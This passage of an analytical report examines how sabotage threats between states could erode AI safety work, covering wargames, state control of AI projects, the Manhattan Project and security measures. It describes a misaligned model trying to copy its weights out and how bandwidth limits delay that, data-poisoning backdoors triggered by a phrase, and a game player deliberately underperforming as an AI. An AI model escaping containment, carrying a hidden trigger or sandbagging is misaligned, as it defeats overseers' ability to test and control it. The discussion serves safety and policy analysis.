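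In two other games of the AI Futures exercise, the organisers made one government unusually competent and worried about AI, and the outcome depended heavily on which government it was. When it was the American government, it led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. When it was China, it regarded both human extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable, while the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to behave. The AIs won easily. A participant in both games noted that China had much less leverage than the United States. Under MAIM, a state in China's position should be able to make effective threats, but one game of each kind cannot show whether it would fail again.

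The second game also shows why these exercises are a poor test of the effects of losing safety work. The person playing the AI drew its goals from a set that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. If the odds stay the same however much testing the developers do, a team that skips its tests is no more likely to get a dangerous AI. A game master could change the odds to reward testing, but the result would reflect the game master's opinion of how well testing works.

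The players also differ from the officials who would make these decisions. Many people who spend a day playing a game about superintelligence already worry about losing control of it. They may protect safety work more than a general or a finance minister would, so the games could understate how much of it a frightened state would cut. They may also expect catastrophe sooner, and so attack sooner to prevent it.

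### Officials who have to respond to an attack

Other RAND exercises have put people with government experience in the targeted state's position. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which players formed a simulated Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on national security. To shape a response, the players needed above all to know who was behind the attack.

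RAND researchers ran seven more two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China uses an online influence campaign to exploit Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, the players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in the time they had, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart.

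This is a problem for the milder steps of MAIM's escalation ladder. Covert sabotage is supposed to warn the targeted state and give it a chance to back down, but it can't serve as a warning if the state doesn't know who attacked it or why. The uncertainty might prevent hasty retaliation, though the players saw the resulting delay as a weakness.

The games are slight evidence that an attack could make a government value safety more. The players concluded that hostile propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. The report therefore recommends credible safety commitments from AI companies, along with better government oversight of frontier development and stronger options for retaliation. But the players acted as government policymakers, not as developers with a deadline, and recommending safety commitments after a game requires no sacrifice. A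 government that saw a rival exploiting fears about unsafe AI could also become suspicious of its own safety critics.

### Experiments and artificial players

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a crisis game many times with experienced national-security professionals, randomly varying the rival's level of AI capability. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this level had no observable effect on the strategies the players chose. That is a reason to doubt that officials automatically panic about a rival's AI. But the games concerned AI in a military crisis, not a race to superintelligence, and the players faced no threat to an AI project of their own.

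An experiment on sabotage threats would give every team an AI project and a budget to divide between speed and safety, then warn half of the teams, chosen at random, that a rival might attack. Running enough games would be difficult. If half of the unthreatened teams protected their safety budget but only 30% of the threatened teams did, an experimenter would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this large difference under the usual statistical standards. If each game tested one team, that would mean 186 games, which would take about 17 years at Intelligence Rising's rate of 43 games in four years.

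Language models could play that many games in days. In *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, a project described on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI models play Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each company represented by its own model. They compete for computing power, capital and influence in one-year steps and face a sudden supply chain disruption. A designer could run a race like this with and without a sabotage threat.

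CSIS has already used an AI player in a game about sabotage, though not about an AI race. In *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan human team played Washington in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, airports and freight railways. An agent trained on past operations may be a good guide to which targets hackers choose, but no past operation shows how Beijing would treat an American project close to superintelligence.

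Models may also behave differently from one game to the next. An article in War on the Rocks about AI players describes crisis games between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The designers expected escalation based on earlier studies, but in the first two games the states avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own agendas in those games. Intelligence Rising puts its players in something close to a race from the start, so a model that avoided war in a border dispute might still rush in Intelligence Rising.

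A writer for Defense One (2025) objects more generally that people are good at reading other people but often misinterpret machines, so a game with an AI player may teach its designers more about how people deal with AI than about the problem they meant to study. This is a serious problem when the AI plays Beijing, but less so when it plays an AI system, since officials in a real race would have to judge what their own systems were doing. In one Western team's game, a human played an AI with goals aligned with people's, but it kept declaring that it was deliberately underperforming whenever the team tried to draw out its abilities. Its teammates, who could not see its goals, assumed it was misaligned.

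## Military and intelligence control of threatened AI projects

In most of these games, a government commands the response to an attack. But companies own most frontier AI, and they can do little about attacks by a foreign state, as Amazon found in the Gulf. A company cannot run its own air defences or credibly threaten retaliation. It may learn that one of its engineers works for a foreign intelligence service only when its own country's agencies tell it.

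Each kind of help comes with conditions. An intelligence agency that warns a company about a spy will want to share the details only with people who have security clearances. Cleared staff have rules about whom they may talk to, and the project has to divide its work so that each person knows only what their job requires. Air defence gives the armed forces a say in where the company builds. A government that risks war to protect a project will probably also want to decide how fast it goes. A company that gradually accepted this protection could still be owned by its shareholders but end up with most of the rules of a weapons laboratory.

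### The case for a national project, and the trap

The best-known proposal for a state-led project was about winning a race and had little to do with protection. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reported. The government would give multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to a passage quoted under a forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The commission did not propose to nationalise any companies.

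Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put more emphasis on protection. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the laboratories' security was far too weak to keep their secrets from China, and he expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' main premise, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. They find only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war:

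- Its rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case the rival is not racing, and there is no reason to race against it.
- It hides the project. They think this unlikely to work, because a rival could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rival expects to win the race and so sees no need to attack. This requires a very close race, which leaves no lead to spend on safety.

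If secrets leak from a state's AI project, its rival keeps up and the project gains no lead. If better security prevents leaks, the rival may conclude that only an attack will stop the project. Tight security also tends to bring the work together in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers are right that AI can give a state a decisive advantage. A state can gain that advantage only if its AI improves extremely quickly, since otherwise its rivals would keep pace, and the faster the AI improves, the less time there is to develop ways of controlling it.

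They also explain why a government might build superintelligence anyway. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad. It will then choose to build. Now suppose there is also a 15% chance, another invented number, that the project starts a war that is just as bad. The chance of disaster from building rises to 23.5%, above the 20% risk of holding back, which is now the better choice.

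In their view, the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Real governments may find restraint less attractive than these payoffs assume.

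The argument is less persuasive to people who, like Stokes, doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance, though they also have less reason to want a crash project. The argument also adds a feedback loop to the worry about sabotage threats. A threat gives a government reason to take over its AI companies, and the takeover looks to the rival like the bid for dominance that the threat was meant to prevent, which gives the rival more reason to attack.

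### What safety work could lose

Outside testing would probably be the first safeguard a project lost under military or intelligence control. OpenAI let outside testers examine GPT-4o even when it was in a hurry, but a classified project could admit only people with clearances. It could still use government laboratories or a cleared review team, but those reviewers would depend on the same government that wanted the system finished.

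A single project would also publish less safety research. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that competing developers have reasons to publish such research, because it makes them look responsible, and to examine each other's systems for faults. A single project lacks that competitive incentive to publish and has no competitors to examine its systems. If its researchers found a better way to detect a deceptive model, secrecy might keep the method from developers abroad, whose accidents could harm everyone.

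Whistleblowing would become much riskier. OpenAI employees spoke to journalists about GPT-4o, but in the United States an employee who did the same about a classified project could go to prison. Employees could still lawfully report concerns to inspectors general and congressional committees, which can act, but mostly out of public view.

Foreign staff would be hard to replace. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Clearance rules would exclude many of them, including safety researchers, and Katzke and Futerman expect heavy surveillance to deter others. Losing them would slow the whole project, which would expose it to the threat of attack for longer, even though a slower pace might seem safer.

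Developers would also lose the freedom to refuse a deadline. Anthropic could postpone training its next model because nobody could order it not to.

### What it could gain

The best argument for military protection comes from the earlier model of a threatened project, in which a state that could test its finished AI system out of enemies' reach did as much safety work as a state under no threat. A company can't easily build such a test site, but a government with guarded tunnels and air defences might be able to.

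Forethought finds the effect on security unclear, however. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke larger and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready.

Merging rival companies would reduce racing between them, which lowers the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Forethought doubts that the reduction would be large, because regulation could also restrain competing companies and competition sometimes improves safety. A merger might also speed up the race with China, which could centralise its own AI in response or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan.

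Pooling every company's chips could give the project a longer lead, and so more time to wait when its systems become dangerous, if the government were willing to use that time. Forethought warns that a country that created a project to beat China would find it politically harder to stop. In autumn 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic supported slower development, but Trump rejected the idea, citing competition with China, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

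A single authority with the power to stop all AI development is useful only if it is willing to do so. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but says nobody should be confident either way.

### What secrecy did to the Manhattan Project

The commission's model was the Manhattan Project, which ran under the US Army from 1942 and built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hurried because they feared Germany would get a bomb first. They did not expect an attack on their own sites, so the case is useful for studying secrecy and military command but provides little evidence about sabotage threats.

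The Manhattan Project's most famous risk review took place in secret and seems to have worked. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn off the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later said it would be better to accept Nazi rule ["than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind"]. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller's calculation rested on unjustified assumptions, and further work confirmed that ignition was practically impossible.

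The case also shows the limits of such a review. Only insiders checked the calculation, and the formal report on it is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. A similar closed group at the same laboratory went on to make the mistake about lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb. Bethe later insisted that the physics ruled ignition out and that nobody had worked out a probability, although Compton's limit of three in a million suggests a measured risk. A few physicists could calculate whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no one can yet calculate the chance that an AI system is misaligned.

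Secrecy also created a risk of accidents at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched the uranium. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled that workers there were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the material was for. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. The physicists could insist on this because the army needed them. The army gave way, and the engineers changed their designs.

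Dissent about the project's purpose fared much worse. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and security officials made him agree not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until it had been offered public terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the petition within secret channels, and Truman never saw it. Oppenheimer later said the laboratory never worked harder to speed up than after Germany surrendered. The project was under a single authority, which could have stopped it once the original danger had passed but did not.

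Groves also had a diplomatic deadline, because Truman wanted the result of the first test for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. The test took place on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened. As at Mayak, secrecy did the most harm to people the project did not need. The army did not warn the ranchers who lived downwind, and it told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

### American state involvement by December 2026

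The American government has become much more involved in AI since 2024, but mostly for reasons other than protecting projects from attack. The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers to speed up research with AI. The order compares the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it does not put the frontier laboratories under government control.

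The White House accord of September 2026 was mainly a response to worries about safety. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntary, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December officials and companies set deadlines for the companies to have an external auditor by the end of the year and for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies comply, they will have more outside scrutiny than before, whereas a secret project would bring less.

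Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon and two civilian agencies. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches and hacks. It will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so an intelligence chief now coordinates AI policy without running an AI project.

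Clayton's statements suggest how he might treat a request for more time. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that he had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, though he compared his approach to the early days of aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety.

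The Justice Department made the clearest protective move in November, when it announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. The task force's founding memorandum refers to safeguarding American leadership in AI "against compromise" and lists misuse by foreign states among its targets, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The government can prosecute spies without taking over the companies they spied on.

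Other proposals for state ownership have economic or political motives. Trump has said he "might" have the government take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as it did in the chipmaker Intel. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from oligarchs. State ownership for either reason could still lead to secrecy if the government later came to fear an attack.

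### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence on whether a developer can refuse the military comes from a dispute unrelated to foreign sabotage. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

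The courts have disagreed about the label, which Hegseth applied under two laws. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

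Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October, arguing that no developer could keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon had reason to worry, since a model that stopped cooperating during an operation could lead to deaths. But developers train models to refuse some requests as a safeguard, and armed forces that expected an attack would have even more reason to see a refusal as a defect.

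The dispute concerned how the military could use a finished model, and there is no sign that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to shorten its tests. Anthropic kept its two limits, which it could do because it had other customers, and Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models from eight other companies in its classified systems. When there are several developers, the government can turn to another if one refuses. If there were only a single state project, a refusal would matter far more, but the people running it would be much less free to refuse.

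### China

The Chinese state already has more power over its AI companies than the American government has over American ones. A 2017 law requires organisations to support national intelligence work, and since 2023 developers have had to submit public chatbots that could influence opinion for a security assessment. Those assessments deal largely with political content and have little to do with protecting AI projects or preventing loss of control.

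Some Chinese measures are protective. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained there. The advice responded to the ordinary risk of espionage and arrest, not to an attack on a data centre.

China's closest known equivalent to the Manhattan Project makes chips rather than training models. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret, state-directed laboratory in Shenzhen that had built a prototype of the machines needed to make the most advanced processors. Some of its engineers worked under false names. The project was a response to American export controls, which are meant to slow Chinese AI without damaging anything. Critics of MAIM would expect a sabotage threat to provoke much the same secrecy and national effort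 to escape the pressure, although a chip factory has no equivalent of the safety tests on a finished model.

Nobody has publicly identified a comparable Chinese project to build superintelligence, so the travel advice may matter more for safety at present. A researcher who cannot go to the United States has fewer chances to exchange findings with American safety researchers or to tell them privately that something has gone wrong.

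## Which defences against sabotage also make AI safer

A company can defend an AI project without coming under military control, by locking up its model weights, vetting its staff and keeping spare copies of its work. Some of these precautions would be worth taking even if no state had threatened the project, because they also prevent accidents or limit the harm from them. Others get in the way of the people who check whether the model is safe.

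### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of AI security use a scale that RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing about 30 experts. Each of the scale's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes the strongest attacker that a system should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, backup tools |
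| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, a watch on every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Few people with access, joint approval of sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

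RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It counted 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. But it studied only theft, not attacks that corrupt training data or disable a system, so a high security level does not guarantee protection against sabotage.

Outsiders mostly have to guess which security level developers have reached. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the highest level, by 2028 or 2029. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about SL3 in 2026, so a determined state could probably still get in. It also describes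 a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is less serious than stealing its weights, but RAND expects a company at SL3 to hold its suppliers to its own security standard.

Companies' security promises vary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 published policies that cover the security of weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that Anthropic was the only developer that said it wanted to keep states out, and that it was not on track to do so. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new policy, Anthropic replaced this goal in 2026 with an industry-wide recommendation that names SL4.

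### Locking up the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and, as Thiergart points out, remove its safety training. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a public leak is permanent, because nobody can recall a file that terrorists have already copied. Guarding the weights therefore reduces the danger from AI even if no rival ever attacks the project.

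It may also help to contain a misaligned model. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat an AI that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, and note that defences against it largely overlap with defences against spies. Their design keeps the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" within a network that has no outside connection, and the hardware limits how much data can leave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the link out of the enclave carries at most 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take a spy or the model itself about 23 days, which gives the staff time to notice. Thiergart does not think any containment would hold a superintelligence indefinitely, but she thinks it could delay an escape.

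Some of the burden would fall on safety researchers. People who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights, so they would have to work inside an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding there and allow a program to run only after it has passed tests and received a digital signature. An experiment that now takes an afternoon might take days. Outside testers would have to visit in person instead of logging in from their own offices, and someone with the highest clearance would have to escort them the whole time.

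Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to a model's weights to the low tens. A threatened project that did so might keep access for the engineers who make the model more capable and remove it for the researchers who look for faults. RAND suggests easing this problem with software that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them. A threatened project could build that software before it cut access.

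### Vetting, joint approval and records

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers by what they can access. The top tiers require interviews with staff and their referees, and the highest tier also requires intensive monitoring. This makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place or recruit a saboteur, but it does little to prevent accidents, since loyal engineers also make mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to stop a state.

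Thiergart proposes a new vetting system open to foreigners who want to work for the American side, to avoid losing foreign researchers because of clearance rules. She considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry, and thinks that compartmentalising information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

Joint approval is more useful for safety. The draft requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two to be present in the secure rooms. This hinders a traitor, and it also stops a tired engineer from deleting the wrong file or a manager from quietly skipping a step. It matters most when it applies to the people in charge. Nobody at Baikonur stopped Marshal Nedelin from overriding the rules, but when a computer requires a second person's key, safety does not depend on a subordinate daring to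 object. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Joint approval is weaker when both people are equally afraid of an attack.

Keeping records may be the easiest way to both defend against sabotage and make AI safer. Karatygin's accident at Mayak happened because five litres of plutonium solution were missing from the records. An AI project that records who changed the training code, which data went in and when the model's behaviour shifted can trace a fault more quickly, whether the cause was a saboteur or a bug, and can show its records to inspectors. But records help only if someone has time to read them, and time to study surprising results was among the first things hurried developers gave up.

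### Checking data and code for tampering

An attacker who poisons a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. To a tester, a backdoored model looks much like a deceptive one, because both pass the tests and misbehave later.

As the Maryland and Sandia researchers noted, a bigger training set offers little protection. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the team did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or more harmful behaviour.

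If it does hold, spot checks will rarely catch an attacker. Suppose 250 documents in a data set of 100 million are poisoned. Reviewers who read 1,000 documents at random have only a 0.25% chance of finding one. If a software bug has garbled 1% of the documents, the same reviewers will almost certainly notice. Checks thorough enough to catch a saboteur will therefore also catch many accidents, but checks that catch ordinary accidents may miss a saboteur.

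The draft standard would hold all outside data in a separate area until automatic filters had examined it, and people would review whatever the filters flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. They would also let a project that lacks staff review only a sample of the flagged material, and a hurried project would probably save time there.

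Good data records would also help against bluffs. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden code in American training runs, or just claim to have done so, to make Washington doubt its own models. A developer that knew where its data and code came from could investigate the claim. Without those records, it would have to either distrust the model or ignore the warning, and in a race it would be tempted to ignore it.

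### Backups and recovery

Saved copies of a model let developers recover from sabotage, undo an accident, or return to an earlier version if the model begins to behave oddly. Developers have to check the copies, because restoring one that an attacker has corrupted would bring back the damage.

Backups also weaken the incentive to hurry. In the earlier model of a threatened project, an attack hazard of 3% a month cut safety work to 11 months and left a 16.7% risk of catastrophe. If the project could recover quickly from two out of three attacks, the effective hazard would fall to 1% a month. The state would then do almost 15 months of safety work and accept an 11.5% risk of catastrophe.

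The strictest protection against theft can make recovery from sabotage harder. At SL5, RAND forbids any backup way to retrieve an encryption key, so an attacker who destroyed the keys would make every encrypted copy unusable. RAND also puts security ahead of keeping the system running, and even bars staff from connecting an outside device to fix an urgent fault. These rules make sense as protection against theft, but a saboteur could exploit them.

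Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that recovers well from AI accidents could eventually overtake one that builds advanced AI first. He is writing about failures of AI systems in the wider economy rather than sabotage, but his argument is one of the few for safety that would also appeal to a minister who cares only about winning.

### Bunkers and dispersal

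Guards and walls do little to make AI safer unless they give developers a protected place to test a finished model. Such places take years to prepare, so the task force's first draft focuses on secure buildings and other measures that developers have to plan early.

Dispersal can be quicker, but it increases the risk of theft. Suppose a project keeps its weights at one site. An attack has a 30% chance of destroying the site, and thieves have a 2% chance of breaking into it each year. The table shows how both risks change as the project adds identical sites, if each is hit or robbed independently.

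| Sites with the weights | Chance that a copy survives an attack on every site | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% |
| 2 | 91% | 4% |
| 3 | 97% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 10% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second copy, while every further copy adds about as much risk of theft as the last. Real sites would bring less benefit and more risk of theft. An enemy who can reach one site can often reach the others, as Iran could in the Gulf, and sites that a frightened government sets up in a hurry may be easy to rob. If each of the four extra sites had a 5% annual risk of theft, the total would be about 20%. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves get round an otherwise strong system.

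Theft is also harder to undo than sabotage, because a state can rebuild a data centre and retrain a model but can't get stolen weights back. A project could reduce the danger by dispersing only encrypted backups and storing the keys elsewhere, so that a thief couldn't read a stolen copy. The backups would preserve the work, but to keep working during an attack, the project would need several sites with chips and weights in use, and each site would need full protection.

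Spreading a single training run over distant sites is harder still, because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several of its data centres, using its own fast network. In late 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network to join a new AI site in Atlanta to others, including one in Wisconsin. Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before it shares the results. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, but that model was far smaller than frontier models. These examples show that companies can already join a few large, visible sites, but not that a state could scatter a frontier training run over many small, hidden ones.

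Thiergart and colleagues say their requirements for SL5 may make distributed training infeasible. They confine each weight enclave to a single building and require any large transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks. The only alternative they suggest, which they call speculative, is for sites to run reinforcement learning separately and exchange updates by disk once a day. If distributed training is infeasible at SL5, a state may have to choose between protecting a project against theft and spreading it across sites so that it is hard to stop with a single strike.

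### Secrecy

Keeping weights secret barely hinders safety researchers elsewhere, since they rarely need a rival's model file, but keeping ideas secret hinders them much more. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. These exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some can leak through a short chat or a glimpse of a screen. To protect them, a company has to control what its staff say. Because methods that make a model more reliable often help make it more capable too, managers who fear a leak may hold back safety findings.

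In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), however, more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons as the second most important priority in AI security. This could warn one laboratory about an attack on another, and laboratories could use the same channels to report accidents. Trusted channels can stay closed to the public, so a project can report its failures while keeping its plans secret.

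### Security against mutual vulnerability

MAIM works only while rivals can sabotage each other's projects, so its supporters have a reason to oppose the strongest defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be secure against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but they call protection against the most capable states implausible. They think attempting it would take years, drive out foreign researchers and raise the risk of escalation. Their target is close to RAND's SL3, which is roughly the level outsiders think the leading developers have already reached.

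Delaney writes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might advise against SL5, because without it rivals could see into each other's projects and stop them by hacking instead of firing missiles. Someone who prefers the race would harden data centres early and invest in distributed training. He presents these as what follows from each preference, not as his own advice.

The table sets each defence's effect on safety beside its effect on a rival's ability to carry out a threat. The entries are judgements.

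| Defence | Main gain for safety | Main cost to safety | Effect on a rival's sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Fewer dangerous models in the wrong hands | Less access for researchers | Stops theft and quiet corruption, not strikes |
| Vetting staff | Small | Loss of some researchers | Fewer insiders to recruit |
| Records and joint approval | Fewer lone mistakes, faults easier to trace | Slight delay | Covert attacks easier to spot |
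| Checking data and code | Finds bugs as well as attacks | Staff time | Poisoning becomes harder |
| Isolated network | May contain a misaligned model | Outside testing becomes slower | Blocks most remote hacking |
| Backups | Developers can undo bad changes | Small if encrypted | Attacks cause shorter delays |
| Bunkers and guards | Possible extra time to test | Money | Blocks break-ins and some strikes |
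| Dispersal | Small | More places to steal from | One strike no longer enough |
| Secrecy | Small | Less outside review | Targets harder to find, mistakes likelier |

Securing weights and isolating networks cause the sharpest conflict, because they bring the largest gains for safety and also block the quieter kinds of sabotage. A state could try to separate these effects by protecting the weights from copying but leaving its data centre above ground and dependent on an ordinary power supply. A rival could then neither steal the model nor corrupt it easily, but could still cut the power. But the rival would have fewer options short of open attack, which is the danger that the supporters of MAIM whom Delaney describes would want to avoid.

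Leaving the weights exposed to a rival state might calm a race, since a rival that keeps up has less need to attack, as Delaney notes. But the rival would then hold a dangerous model that its developers could no longer monitor or correct, and the leader would lose time it might have used for testing. SL3 may also not stay good enough to stop terrorists. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make weaker attackers steadily more capable, which is part of his case for a national effort to reach the highest level.

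In the earlier model, a defence can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on what the state would have done without it. If stopping is worth 0.2 to a state, it gives up its project at an attack hazard of 3% a month. Defences that lower the hazard to 1% make the project worth 0.24, so the state carries on and accepts an 11.5% risk of catastrophe. For a state that would have carried on anyway, the same defences reduce the risk. This also applies to backups, although they do not hide the project or block an attack.

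The experts in *AI Security Priorities* did not share MAIM's goal of keeping projects vulnerable. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security services and could profit from several of the recommendations. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The authors did not list a deterrence strategy among the proposals likely to bring Irregular business.

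A rival's reaction to these defences may depend on when developers adopt them. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare in advance so that they can reach the highest security level within six months of deciding to. Developers could prepare without committing to the move, but a rival that relied on sabotage could see it as the start of a dash to superintelligence, and would have about six months before its threat stopped working.

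## Whether sabotage threats raise or lower the risk of AI catastrophe

A sabotage threat can make an AI project more dangerous and still make the world safer, because a project that never finishes cannot cause a catastrophe. Finding out which effect is larger means adding up three things:

1. the chance that the targeted state finishes its project, multiplied by the chance that the finished system causes a catastrophe
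2. the same product for the threatening state's own project
3. the harm from the attacks themselves, including any war they start

No published estimate appears to cover all three. The earlier model of a threatened project estimates the first using invented numbers, so it can show how the risks trade off but not how large they are.

### Fear of attack and real attacks

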